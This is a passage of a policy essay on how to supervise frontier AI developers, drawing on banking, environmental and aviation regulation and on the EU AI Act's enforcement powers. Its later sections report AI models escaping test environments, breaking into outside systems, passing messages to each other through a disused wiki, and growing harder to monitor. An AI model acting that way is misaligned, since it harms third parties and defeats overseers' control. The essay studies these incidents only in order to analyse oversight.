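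One remedy is to keep disclosures confidential, which reduces L. American courts recognise a bank examination privilege, which lets a banking agency withhold its examiners' opinions and the bank's replies from people suing the bank. The privilege belongs to the agency, so a bank can't waive it. It generally doesn't cover purely factual information, and a judge can override it for a good enough reason. Congress also lets a bank show its supervisor confidential legal advice without losing the right to keep it from others.

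A similar rule for AI would let the family of someone harmed by a chatbot obtain the developer's test results from the developer, but usually not the supervisor's criticism of them. That seems a fair compromise, although the criticism might be the best evidence that managers knew about the danger. The privilege doesn't stop the agency from using what it learns in its own enforcement actions, as bank regulators do. SB 53 has a similar gap, because it exempts incident reports from California's public records law but doesn't bar the Attorney General from suing over what they reveal.

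Other regulators reduce the penalty itself. Under a policy that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised in 2000, a company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and repairs it promptly can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. It refuses the discount for repeated violations and for those that caused serious harm. A supervisor of AI developers could copy most of this policy. A developer that reported skipping a safeguard would give up the $300 million it had gained but pay nothing more, and it wouldn't get the discount if it repeated the violation.

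Since 1976, pilots and others in American aviation have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration doesn't use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for many accidental breaches if the pilot reported them within ten days. It would be much harder to keep one of ten AI developers anonymous than one of hundreds of thousands of pilots, because a useful account of an incident would often identify the company.

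Whistleblowers help in a different way, by raising p. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. On a $1 billion fine, that would be at least $100 million. A company that thinks an employee may report it has a strong reason to report itself first. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for concerns about catastrophic risk, and to send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern. But it offers no reward, and its special protection against retaliation covers only staff whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the product team who notices a missing test would have to rely on more general employment law. Very large rewards might also do harm by making people reluctant to admit mistakes to colleagues who could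 profit from reporting them.

### Starting with persuasion

Self-reporting rules cover how officials should treat a company that confesses. Officials also need a policy for a company that admits to a weakness and then does nothing about it. The best-known answer comes from *Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist. The book arranges a regulator's powers in a pyramid. Persuasion, which regulators use most, forms the wide base. Above it are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and finally its withdrawal. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down once the company has fixed the problem.

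Ayres and Braithwaite argue that regulators should start gently because many companies want to obey the law, and treating them as criminals may destroy that goodwill. They argue that harsher penalties are also needed because some companies will cheat if they can, and because the possibility of punishment helps well-meaning managers win arguments with their colleagues. Wills hopes AI supervision could work similarly, with officials beginning with informal guidance and developers able to earn lighter oversight by being forthcoming.

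This approach depends on the developer and the supervisor having to deal with each other again. Suppose a developer can save $100 million by ignoring a supervisor's advice, and the supervisor will respond with extra examinations and restrictions that cost the company $40 million a quarter. The company will take the advice if it expects three more quarters of this, which would cost it $120 million, but not if it expects only two, which would cost it $80 million. Frontier developers release models several times a year, so they would normally deal with their supervisor often enough for the approach to work. But some of their leaders believe that whoever builds sufficiently powerful AI first will gain a decisive advantage. A company that thinks it is six months from that point may not care much how officials treat it next year.

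Companies must also believe that the regulator would use the harshest penalties, at the top of the pyramid. Withdrawing a frontier developer's permission to train models would hurt millions of customers and many shareholders, and politicians might object that it helped China. Nineteenth-century bank examiners had the same problem when they threatened to close banks. An AI supervisor would need intermediate sanctions it could use without causing a crisis, such as barring one model from one kind of work.

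The hardest condition to meet is that officials can see whether a company is cooperating. A regulator that can't tell a real repair from a cosmetic one will reward both. It may also keep relying on persuasion, the base of the pyramid, out of habit, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did. Regular friendly contact increases the risk of regulatory capture, so Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting public-interest groups see what the regulator sees and take part in its negotiations. Where that information includes model weights and unreleased test results, only a few people with security clearance could fill this role.

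A more basic objection is that escalation assumes the early failures are survivable, so that officials can respond more firmly next time. If a developer's first serious failure helps someone start a pandemic, a firmer response afterwards would come too late. Ayres and Braithwaite's defenders can reply that starting with persuasion is only a presumption, which officials should drop when the danger is great enough. A supervisor could use persuasion for late paperwork but go straight to an order when a developer's safeguards against biological weapons fail. It could also escalate after a near miss, without waiting for harm. But officials would have to recognise the dangerous weakness in advance, and they would often be unsure which of twenty open findings it was.

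### Escalating penalties under the Clean Air Act

The EPA has used escalation on a very large scale. Under the Clean Air Act, it labels plants with serious or repeated breaches "high priority violators". These plants face more inspections, higher fines and fixed deadlines, and they keep the label until they have resolved every outstanding violation, including minor ones. In 2011, workers at a Texas oil refinery caused a leak by closing a valve that should have stayed open, and the EPA gave the refinery the label. When the refinery had another small release the next year, the fine was twice as large as for similar releases before. It eventually made two investments in pollution control and monitoring, and lost the label in 2013.

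*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimated the effects of this escalation using records from 2007 to 2013 on 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting industries. About 88% of the plants never had a recorded violation period, and only 4% were ever labeled high priority violators. High priority violators made a large investment in pollution control in 17.5% of quarters, compared with 4.9% for ordinary violators. This difference doesn't prove that the label caused the investment, because the worst plants also have the most to fix.

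Blundell and colleagues built a model in which each plant compares the cost of investing now with the inspections, fines and labels it can expect if it waits. They estimated those costs from what the plants actually did, then simulated how the same plants would behave under different rules.

| Change to the rules | Pollution damage | Average fines |
|---|---|---|
| All violators face the same fines, with average fines held constant | Up 164% | Unchanged |
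| All violators face the same fines, with damage held constant | Unchanged | Up 519% |
| Fines double for high priority violators | Down 3.3% | Up 13% |
| Fines equal the full pollution damage | Down 13.7% | 173 times as high |

Without escalation, the same total of fines would leave more than two and a half times as much damage. Escalation is efficient partly because plants' repair costs differ and the EPA can't see them. Plants that can repair cheaply do so after a mild penalty, so the EPA can save its large fines for those that still haven't made repairs. Raising the top fines further would add little.

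These results come from simulations, because the EPA never abolished escalation. The simulations assume that plants correctly judged their chances of inspection and punishment. Blundell and colleagues also had detailed pollution figures for only some years. They inferred most investments from the regulator's codes for resolved problems, so they missed smaller improvements. The effect varied a lot between industries. Without escalation, fines would have to rise by 284% for utilities and 1,094% for mining to hold damage constant.

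The study supports escalation for the ordinary failures of AI developers, such as late reports or poor record-keeping. It gives much less support for using escalation against catastrophic risk, because the savings come from leniency towards first offences. In the simulation, fines equal to the full damage cut the share of plants in ordinary violation by more than half, which shows how many first offences the existing system tolerates. Society can accept some extra pollution while regulators learn which plants resist complying, but an AI developer's first offence could be catastrophic.

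One quarter after investing in repairs, 49% of the high priority violators had returned to full compliance, 26% had become ordinary violators, and 25% were still high priority violators. Expensive repairs to industrial plants don't always succeed quickly, so a supervisor should relax its limits on an AI developer only after a safeguard passes a test, not as soon as the company has spent money on it.

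### Letting inspectors choose in Gujarat

Before officials can escalate, they have to find the companies that deserve it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the pollution regulator can close a plant, cut off its utilities or make it install equipment, but it has too few qualified inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules prescribe. It uses its own judgement about where to send them, which could be sensible or could be a cover for favouritism.

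Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a field experiment run jointly with the regulator. J-PAL, the research network that hosted the project, describes the design in a summary of the same title. The researchers took 960 highly polluting plants in three districts and randomly assigned 481 to receive extra inspections and 479 to a comparison group. Each plant in the inspection group was due at least one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, or about three a year on average. Inspectors could not choose which plants in the group got the extra visits.

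The extra visits more than doubled the rate of inspection but only slightly improved compliance. Duflo and colleagues think this is because random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves. When inspectors had a choice, half the plants got less than one visit a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The researchers used a model based on the experiment to estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would.

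This is fairly good evidence for giving supervisors discretion. The experiment itself shows that many more random inspections did little, while the threefold figure depends on the model. The finding also concerns only discretion over where to inspect, so it doesn't show that officials are equally good at deciding whether to punish what they find. Duflo and colleagues add that the regulator had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

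There are so few frontier developers that a supervisor could visit all of them and would only have to choose which systems and teams to examine at each. The Gujarat inspectors probably did well because they had some idea of which plants were dirty. An AI supervisor would have weaker clues at first, and a developer might learn to steer it towards well-run teams. It would make sense to let examiners choose most of their targets and to pick a few at random, partly to test how well the examiners choose.

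### Facebook's two orders

An enforcement agency without a supervisor's powers can obtain some of them by settling a case, as the FTC did with Facebook in 2012. According to Help Net Security's *FTC wants Facebook to boost accountability and transparency, imposes $5 billion penalty*, the settlement order barred Facebook from misrepresenting how it protected and shared personal information, and required it to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. The order also required outside assessments every two years for two decades. These terms gave the FTC continuing information about one company's internal controls, which no American privacy statute would have provided.

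In 2017 the auditing firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively, but the following year the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. After an investigation of more than a year, the FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had breached the duty to run a reasonable programme by letting financial considerations affect how it enforced its rules against outside users of its data. Facebook paid the $5 billion penalty for violating the first order and accepted a stricter one. The new order required Facebook to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, review new products for privacy risks and accept closer monitoring by an outside assessor.

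In 2023, the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaching the second order as well, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). The agency wanted to reopen the settlement and add restrictions, including one on making money from children's data. MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions* reports that Meta argued only a federal court could revise the terms. The FTC disagreed, and an appeals court let Meta's challenge proceed in May 2025. In April 2026, the two sides were still arguing over whether the FTC could reopen the case, as MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) shows.

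The penalty for breaking the first order came seven years after the order itself, and three years of argument over the second order didn't settle who could change it. Orders like these are still useful, because a company that has signed one can no longer say its promises were voluntary. But an order about a developer's safety tests would go out of date within months, so it would need to include from the start a way for officials to revise it, perhaps through a yearly review that a judge must complete by a short deadline.

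### OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California

In October 2025, state officials gained continuing oversight of OpenAI without accusing it of anything. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware charity and later built a large business under the charity's control. In 2024 it planned to end that control. Attorneys general supervise charities, and Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries under state law, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California both investigated. OpenAI dropped its original plan and proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) that the charity would still control. California's Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would not go to court to oppose the new plan, and Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a formal statement of no objection.

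They required commitments in return. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists them. The charity alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the charity's board can require precautions, and can halt a release even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on its board.

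The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) adds regular contact. Senior managers must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of the charity's strategy committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations before these meetings. It must also give 21 days' notice before the charity agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a move out of California, and the state can hire experts to review such a change at the charity's expense. The arrangement can end only by written agreement, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

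This looks much like supervision, but the state has few of a supervisor's powers. Bonta can't stop a release himself and has to rely on a committee of OpenAI's own charity to do it. The memorandum doesn't entitle him to test results for unreleased models, and it sets no fine for breaking a commitment. The experts that OpenAI's charity pays for can review only the listed corporate changes. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen said in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory", since it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. The Not For Private Gain campaigners, who had examined the original plan critically, were more hopeful, and quoted Jennings as saying that her office was not shy about going to court.

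Other states can't easily repeat the bargain. OpenAI needed the attorneys general not to object, and it was in a hurry. No charity controls Google or Anthropic, so a state can't use charity law to ask them for the same promises. The attorneys general also had most of their leverage before the restructuring went through, and since then they have had to rely mainly on the threat of litigation.

Bonta carried out that threat in November 2026, though apparently without relying on the memorandum. OpenAI's senior managers must still be available to meet his office every quarter, and the memorandum does not limit what the state's lawyers may do in court with what they learn.

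## The European Union's steps from information request to fine

California's agreement with OpenAI gives the state regular meetings but few powers. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, can demand information and impose very large fines under a single law, the EU's 2024 AI Act. The Act placed duties on developers of general-purpose models from August 2025 and let the Commission enforce them from 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office questions developers, tests their models and prepares penalties. It is the first body to hold both binding supervisory powers and penalty powers over frontier developers.

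The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models escaping human control. As passed in 2024, the Act presumed that a model posed such risks if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

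### From dialogue to fine

The AI Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, in which it questions a developer about its practices and helps the developer improve them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where the dialogues aren't enough.

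| Step | What triggers it | Safeguards for the company | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | The Office's own choice | Taking part is voluntary | None, but a formal request may follow |
| Information request (Article 91) | A wish to check compliance | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline | A fine for refusing or misleading |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | The Office must first consult the member states' AI Board | A fine for refusing access |
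| Required measures or market restriction (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate | A hearing, except in an emergency; the company can offer commitments | A fine for not complying |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | Preliminary findings, a hearing and review by the EU's Court of Justice | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

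The Commission can request information without suspecting a violation, so these requests are closer to a bank supervisor's methods than to a prosecutor's. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, pointed out in The Next Web that the Commission can fine a company for refusing a request or giving misleading answers, even if it proves no other violation. SB 53's fine for hiding an incident is much smaller.

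The European fine may still not be enough to make every company honest, because the maximum for a misleading answer is the same as the maximum for the breach it conceals. Suppose that an honest answer would certainly bring the full fine F, and that the Commission could impose a second F for lying. A company that lies pays 2F with probability q, the chance that officials find out. Honesty is cheaper when

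2qF > F, or equivalently q > 0.5

A company that thinks officials have less than a 50% chance of catching a lie would save money on average by lying. The Office therefore needs a way to check the information companies give it.

Evaluation is the main step between an information request and a fine. The AI Office can evaluate a model if a company's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, according to the text at ai-act-law.eu. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft procedural rules also covered model weights and the infrastructure that hosts them.

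The next power resembles a supervisory finding with legal force. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, *Article 93* lets the European Commission request measures to reduce it, apparently without having to show that the company broke a rule. The company can offer its own commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Despite the word "request", the Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply.

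Under Article 93, the Commission seems to need an evaluation before it can demand a better safeguard against a systemic risk, but it can ask a company to withdraw the whole model whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". A court would presumably want good evidence before it upheld a withdrawal. Even so, the milder remedy may take longer, and a supervisor trying to fix a weak safeguard before a launch would want it to be the faster one.

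The Commission doesn't have to go through every step before fining a company. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists a breach of the Act itself among the grounds for a fine, with no evaluation required beforehand. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Above that, the maximum is 3% of turnover. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the maximum for a violation of SB 53.

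Compared with a bank supervisor, the Commission mainly lacks access to people. The law firm Orrick (2024) noted that the Act gave the Commission no direct power to interview model developers' staff, take statements or inspect premises, although the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets give it such powers. According to Mondaq, the Office can now do these things for certain AI systems, including products that a company builds on its own model. Officials might therefore be able to question engineers about a chatbot, but not about the model underneath it. Without interviews, they can't easily compare employees' accounts the way bank supervisors do.

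### The Code of Practice and the Scientific Panel

The Act describes developers' duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio drafted the Code, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

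The Code's signatories promise to reassess their risks after a serious incident, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. These promises give officials something more definite to check than a general duty to reduce systemic risk. They are also harder to escape than a framework under SB 53, because a company can't rewrite the Code by itself. A company that stops following the Code would have to persuade the Office that its own approach is just as good.

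The European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the Scientific Panel for renewable two-year terms, with no more than three from any one country. They advise the Office on how to evaluate models, and they can send it a qualified alert about a systemic risk. An alert gives the Office a reason to evaluate a model even if the developer has answered every question. This could help with the checklist problem that Tarullo described in banking. But most of the experts have jobs at universities or research groups, so they can't watch a developer every day.

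### The first four months

The Commission's new powers took effect just after a series of accidents. During the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had left their test environments and gained access to outside organisations' systems. On 31 July, two days before the Commission could fine anyone, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that officials were already talking to both companies. Google reported a similar incident in September.

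The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August, but accounts differ on the day. Mondaq gives 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received requests. The Commission announced the requests on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

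The Commission asked some developers about safety, specifically how they secured their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. It sent other requests to companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said not every developer received a request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them. Companies that cooperated thus received lighter treatment. This is how responsive regulation should work if officials are asking those companies equally hard questions in private.

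OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Office documents about the summer's incidents. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Scientific Panel also held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The French technology site KultureGeek reports in *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* that the Commission sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November.

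On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might slip to January. It had not opened them by 6 December. A spokesperson said that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies, as Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, records. (Some outlets had announced an investigation in October, but an information request comes before formal proceedings.)

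California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face eight days before the Commission reportedly received answers to its questions, even though California has no supervisory team. The comparison is slightly unfair because the Commission wanted to understand the incidents before accusing anyone. But four months is a long time for a supervisor to spend on written questions, and OpenAI shelved one model and released another in that time.

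The companies' incident reporting has also been patchy. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not reported a May incident in which its models left a test and interacted with an outside software service (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). In a separate case, researchers found that OpenAI's agents had spent two months posting on a disused German-language wiki. OpenAI eventually reported this, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The date matters because the Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay.

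Part of the problem is that the Code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and the wiki incident fitted neither category neatly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Agents that use a public website to pass messages to each other may do no measurable damage, but a supervisor would want to know about them. Fixed reporting categories will probably keep missing the strangest incidents, which may be the most informative. A supervisor who can request information about anything unusual depends less on the categories.

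### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The planned proceedings raise a difficult legal question, because the models were still being tested when they escaped. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If this exclusion covers models being tested, the developer arguably had no duty under the Act to contain them.

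Several people who know the law well take this argument seriously. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places a product on the market, and that lawyers have no clear consensus about earlier stages. Four members of the European Parliament went further and argued that the rules don't apply to research, testing or development, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*. One of them was Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act.

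The Commission disagrees, but its officials have described its position in different ways. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers a model's whole life, starting with its large pre-training run. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it could enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

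If the duties run from the start of training, the Commission can fault a developer for testing a dangerous model in a poorly secured environment, whether or not the model escapes. If they begin only when the model escapes, the developer's mistake came before any duty existed. The Commission might then have a case against the company for responding or reporting slowly, but hardly any case over the test itself. It also could not intervene before the escape, which is the main purpose of supervision.

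The best argument for the Commission's broader reading is in Article 55, which requires developers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release or use. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a complete exemption for testing. One possible compromise is that a company that later releases a model is responsible for how it developed that model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on the European market would then give the Commission a basis to act, at least where they share a training run or safety process with the models that escaped. Bloomberg's sources suggest a similar approach, in which the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. However, this would leave out a model that a company uses internally and never releases. SB 53 is clearer because it expressly covers internal use.

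Even if the Commission won the argument, it would not have a good remedy. It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these measures have little effect on a model that isn't on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the model and moved to another. He suggested that regulators spell out which measures they could require, such as cutting models off from the internet until the company has fixed the problem. Cutting off internet access would address the cause of these incidents more directly than a recall, but the Commission would probably have to evaluate the model first.

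A court may have to decide whether European law covers developers' test environments. A judgment would be slow, but it would settle the question for every developer, and the Commission would then know whether it needs to ask legislators for an amendment.

### Dialogue or early fines

Civil-society groups wanted the Commission to use its penalties from the beginning. Before the powers took effect, researchers and campaigners wrote to the Commission's leaders that the regime's credibility depended on penalties "being used in appropriate circumstances". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. In the autumn, another open letter, which Uuk describes, urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with further measures, up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories,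 who included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also wanted officials to verify what developers report, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

The American paper mills broke the rules less often after regulators fined a neighbouring mill, which lends some support to these groups' view. Frontier developers are now judging how strict the AI Office is, and four months without a fine will have influenced their judgment.

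The Commission has reasons to be patient. An official told Soares in July that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers, which suits an agency that still has a lot to learn about the technology. Regnier says the rules have already made companies hand over information, but he declined to give details, so it is hard to judge how much this has achieved. A fine would also raise the question of how far the Act covers models being tested, and losing in court could weaken the Commission's position with every other developer.

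Pressure from Washington leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the Commission is waiting because dialogue works or because a fine could hurt European trade. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the EU's digital markets law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened substantial tariffs. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi he feared that the administration would treat action under the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests too. The Commission also conducts the EU's trade negotiations, so the people who approve a fine on OpenAI would have to deal with the consequences for European exporters. Benifei has called for the AI Office to have operational independence, which would at least separate decisions about fines from decisions about trade.

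A narrow first penalty might satisfy both sides better than a large one. If a developer missed a deadline or gave an incomplete answer to an Article 91 request, the Commission could fine it without first proving that the Act covers laboratory tests. There is no sign so far that OpenAI or Anthropic has done either. Such a fine would also help the Commission keep getting the information that the rest of its enforcement depends on. It would be less useful against a company that answers every question promptly while running careless tests.

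### Thirty-five people

Touzet estimates that only about 35 people at the AI Office work on enforcement. The Swedish business site Dagens PS describes them as the staff overseeing the most capable models and reports that the job will probably need more than 150. A Commission official told Soares in July that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. A later press report put the total at around 125. Counting everyone in the compliance and safety teams gives 72 people doing relevant work, but some of them also handle rules unrelated to frontier models.

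A staff of 35 would provide three or four people for each of ten frontier developers, compared with about 21 for each company that the New York Fed supervised. The higher estimate of 150 staff would provide 15 per developer, which looks reasonable for continuous supervision. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. Even if it gets them all and uses them only for this work, it will have 73 people, less than half of that estimate. Hiring is also slow, partly because AI companies offer more than the EU's fixed pay scales allow.

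With 35 people, the Office can run an enforcement programme, sending written questions to dozens of companies and building one or two cases at a time. Even a few cases could have a large effect, because the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. But the Office has too few people to also read each developer's test results every week, follow up dozens of findings and notice when a safety team's worries don't reach the managers. Touzet therefore wants it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, though some members of parliament and campaigners have other priorities for it. With its present staff, the Office is likely to work mostly as an enforcement agency with unusually good rights to information, whatever powers the Act gives it.

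Information from other people can make up for some of the shortage. The Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with developers, and another for businesses that build products on a developer's model and suspect the developer of breaking the Act. These businesses have a legal right to complain, and a well-documented complaint could give officials the basis for a request. Both channels raise the chance of detection with few resources, but people tend to report problems they already recognise as breaches.

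A further obstacle, which more staff wouldn't remove, is that most frontier developers are American. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, but the American export-control order that month then delayed the testing. An EU official admitted to journalists that this could happen again. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine Anthropic for refusing access for an evaluation under Article 92, but another American order like the one in June could forbid the company to grant that access.

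## Whether stability and conduct should have separate regulators

The AI Office's small staff regulate both conduct, by checking developers' copyright policies and training-data summaries, and stability, by checking the safety of their most dangerous models. Financial regulators have argued for thirty years about whether one agency can do both jobs well, and Britain has tried both a single regulator and separate ones.

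### Three kinds of separation

Under the twin-peaks arrangement, one agency regulates stability and another regulates conduct. Its supporters worry that a single agency responsible for both would neglect one of them.

A government can also separate examiners from prosecutors, even within a single agency, as Hayne recommended for ASIC, Australia's conduct regulator. One drawback, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2019) pointed out, is that enforcement staff may disagree with the rest of the agency. A company could then follow its supervisor's advice and still be taken to court.

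Separating safety oversight from industry promotion is a different question. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that officials who wanted more reactors would be slow to find fault with them, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

A government can give stability and conduct to separate regulators, separate enforcement staff from supervisors, or keep a regulator independent of ministers who promote the industry. It can make any one of these choices without the others, though people often confuse them. Australia has had separate agencies for stability and conduct since 1998, yet Hayne still thought ASIC, the conduct regulator, should keep its enforcement staff further from the companies. An AI safety agency could separate its prosecutors from its supervisors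 and still answer to a minister whose main task is to help AI companies grow.

### Taylor's case for twin peaks

Michael Taylor, a British specialist in financial regulation, published *Twin Peaks: A Regulatory Structure for the New Century* in 1995, when Britain had separate regulators for banks, insurers, stockbrokers and others. Fin24's *Twin Peaks is not for SA* (2014) recounts his argument that regulation has two separate aims, keeping the financial system sound and protecting consumers. He proposed one commission for each aim, both covering every kind of financial company. Taylor later recalled that people had previously thought the structure of regulation made little practical difference.

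Regulating stability and regulating conduct are different kinds of work, and few officials are good at both. Stability supervisors study a company's finances and try to prevent a failure, usually in private. Conduct regulators investigate complaints and often want publicity, because it warns customers and deters other companies.

The aims can also conflict. Suppose a weak bank has overcharged its customers. A conduct regulator would want the bank to repay them immediately, but a stability supervisor may fear that the bank would fail if it did. In a single agency, a senior official settles the argument and the public may never hear about it, while two agencies would find it harder to hide the disagreement.

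A single regulator has advantages too. Companies deal with one set of officials, problems are less likely to fall between two agencies, and staff can connect evidence about conduct with evidence about stability. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's single regulator, gave an example in *The Turner Review*, his 2009 report on the banking crisis. If a bank sells loans too aggressively, its customers suffer and the bank itself becomes riskier.

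After the 1997 election, Britain's new Labour government announced a single regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which replaced nine existing bodies. As Taylor explained in *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, banks, brokers and insurers had moved into one another's businesses, and a system built around the old divisions no longer fitted them. That was a good reason to merge the regulators of different kinds of company, but not to merge stability with conduct, because Taylor's two commissions would also have covered the whole industry. The Scandinavian countries had already merged their regulators, but those agencies dealt only with financial soundness.

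### Northern Rock and the end of the FSA

Northern Rock was a British mortgage lender that relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets. Lending in those markets shrank sharply in August 2007, and in September the Bank of England had to give it emergency loans while depositors queued outside its branches. The government nationalised it the following February. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* reports that eighteen months before the collapse, an FSA panel had decided that Northern Rock needed only the lightest supervision and had lengthened the gap between its major reviews from two years to three.

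In March 2008, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) published a summary of its internal auditors' findings on its supervision of Northern Rock. The auditors found that supervisors had failed to press the bank's managers about how changing markets threatened its business, and that managers at the FSA hadn't checked the supervisors' work properly. They also found that the FSA had put too few people on the bank and had not made full use of the information it held about risks. According to an American embassy cable reproduced in Scoop's *UK Financial Services Authority Admits Failings Re Northern Rock*, the supervisory staff also changed often and rarely met the bank's managers.

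An agency concerned only with stability could have made all of these mistakes, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors later made some similar ones. The auditors did recommend more attention to financial soundness, including whether banks could survive a loss of funding, so they evidently thought the FSA had paid it too little. But they considered Northern Rock an extreme case among the companies they reviewed. The FSA's board added that even acceptable supervision might not have saved the bank.

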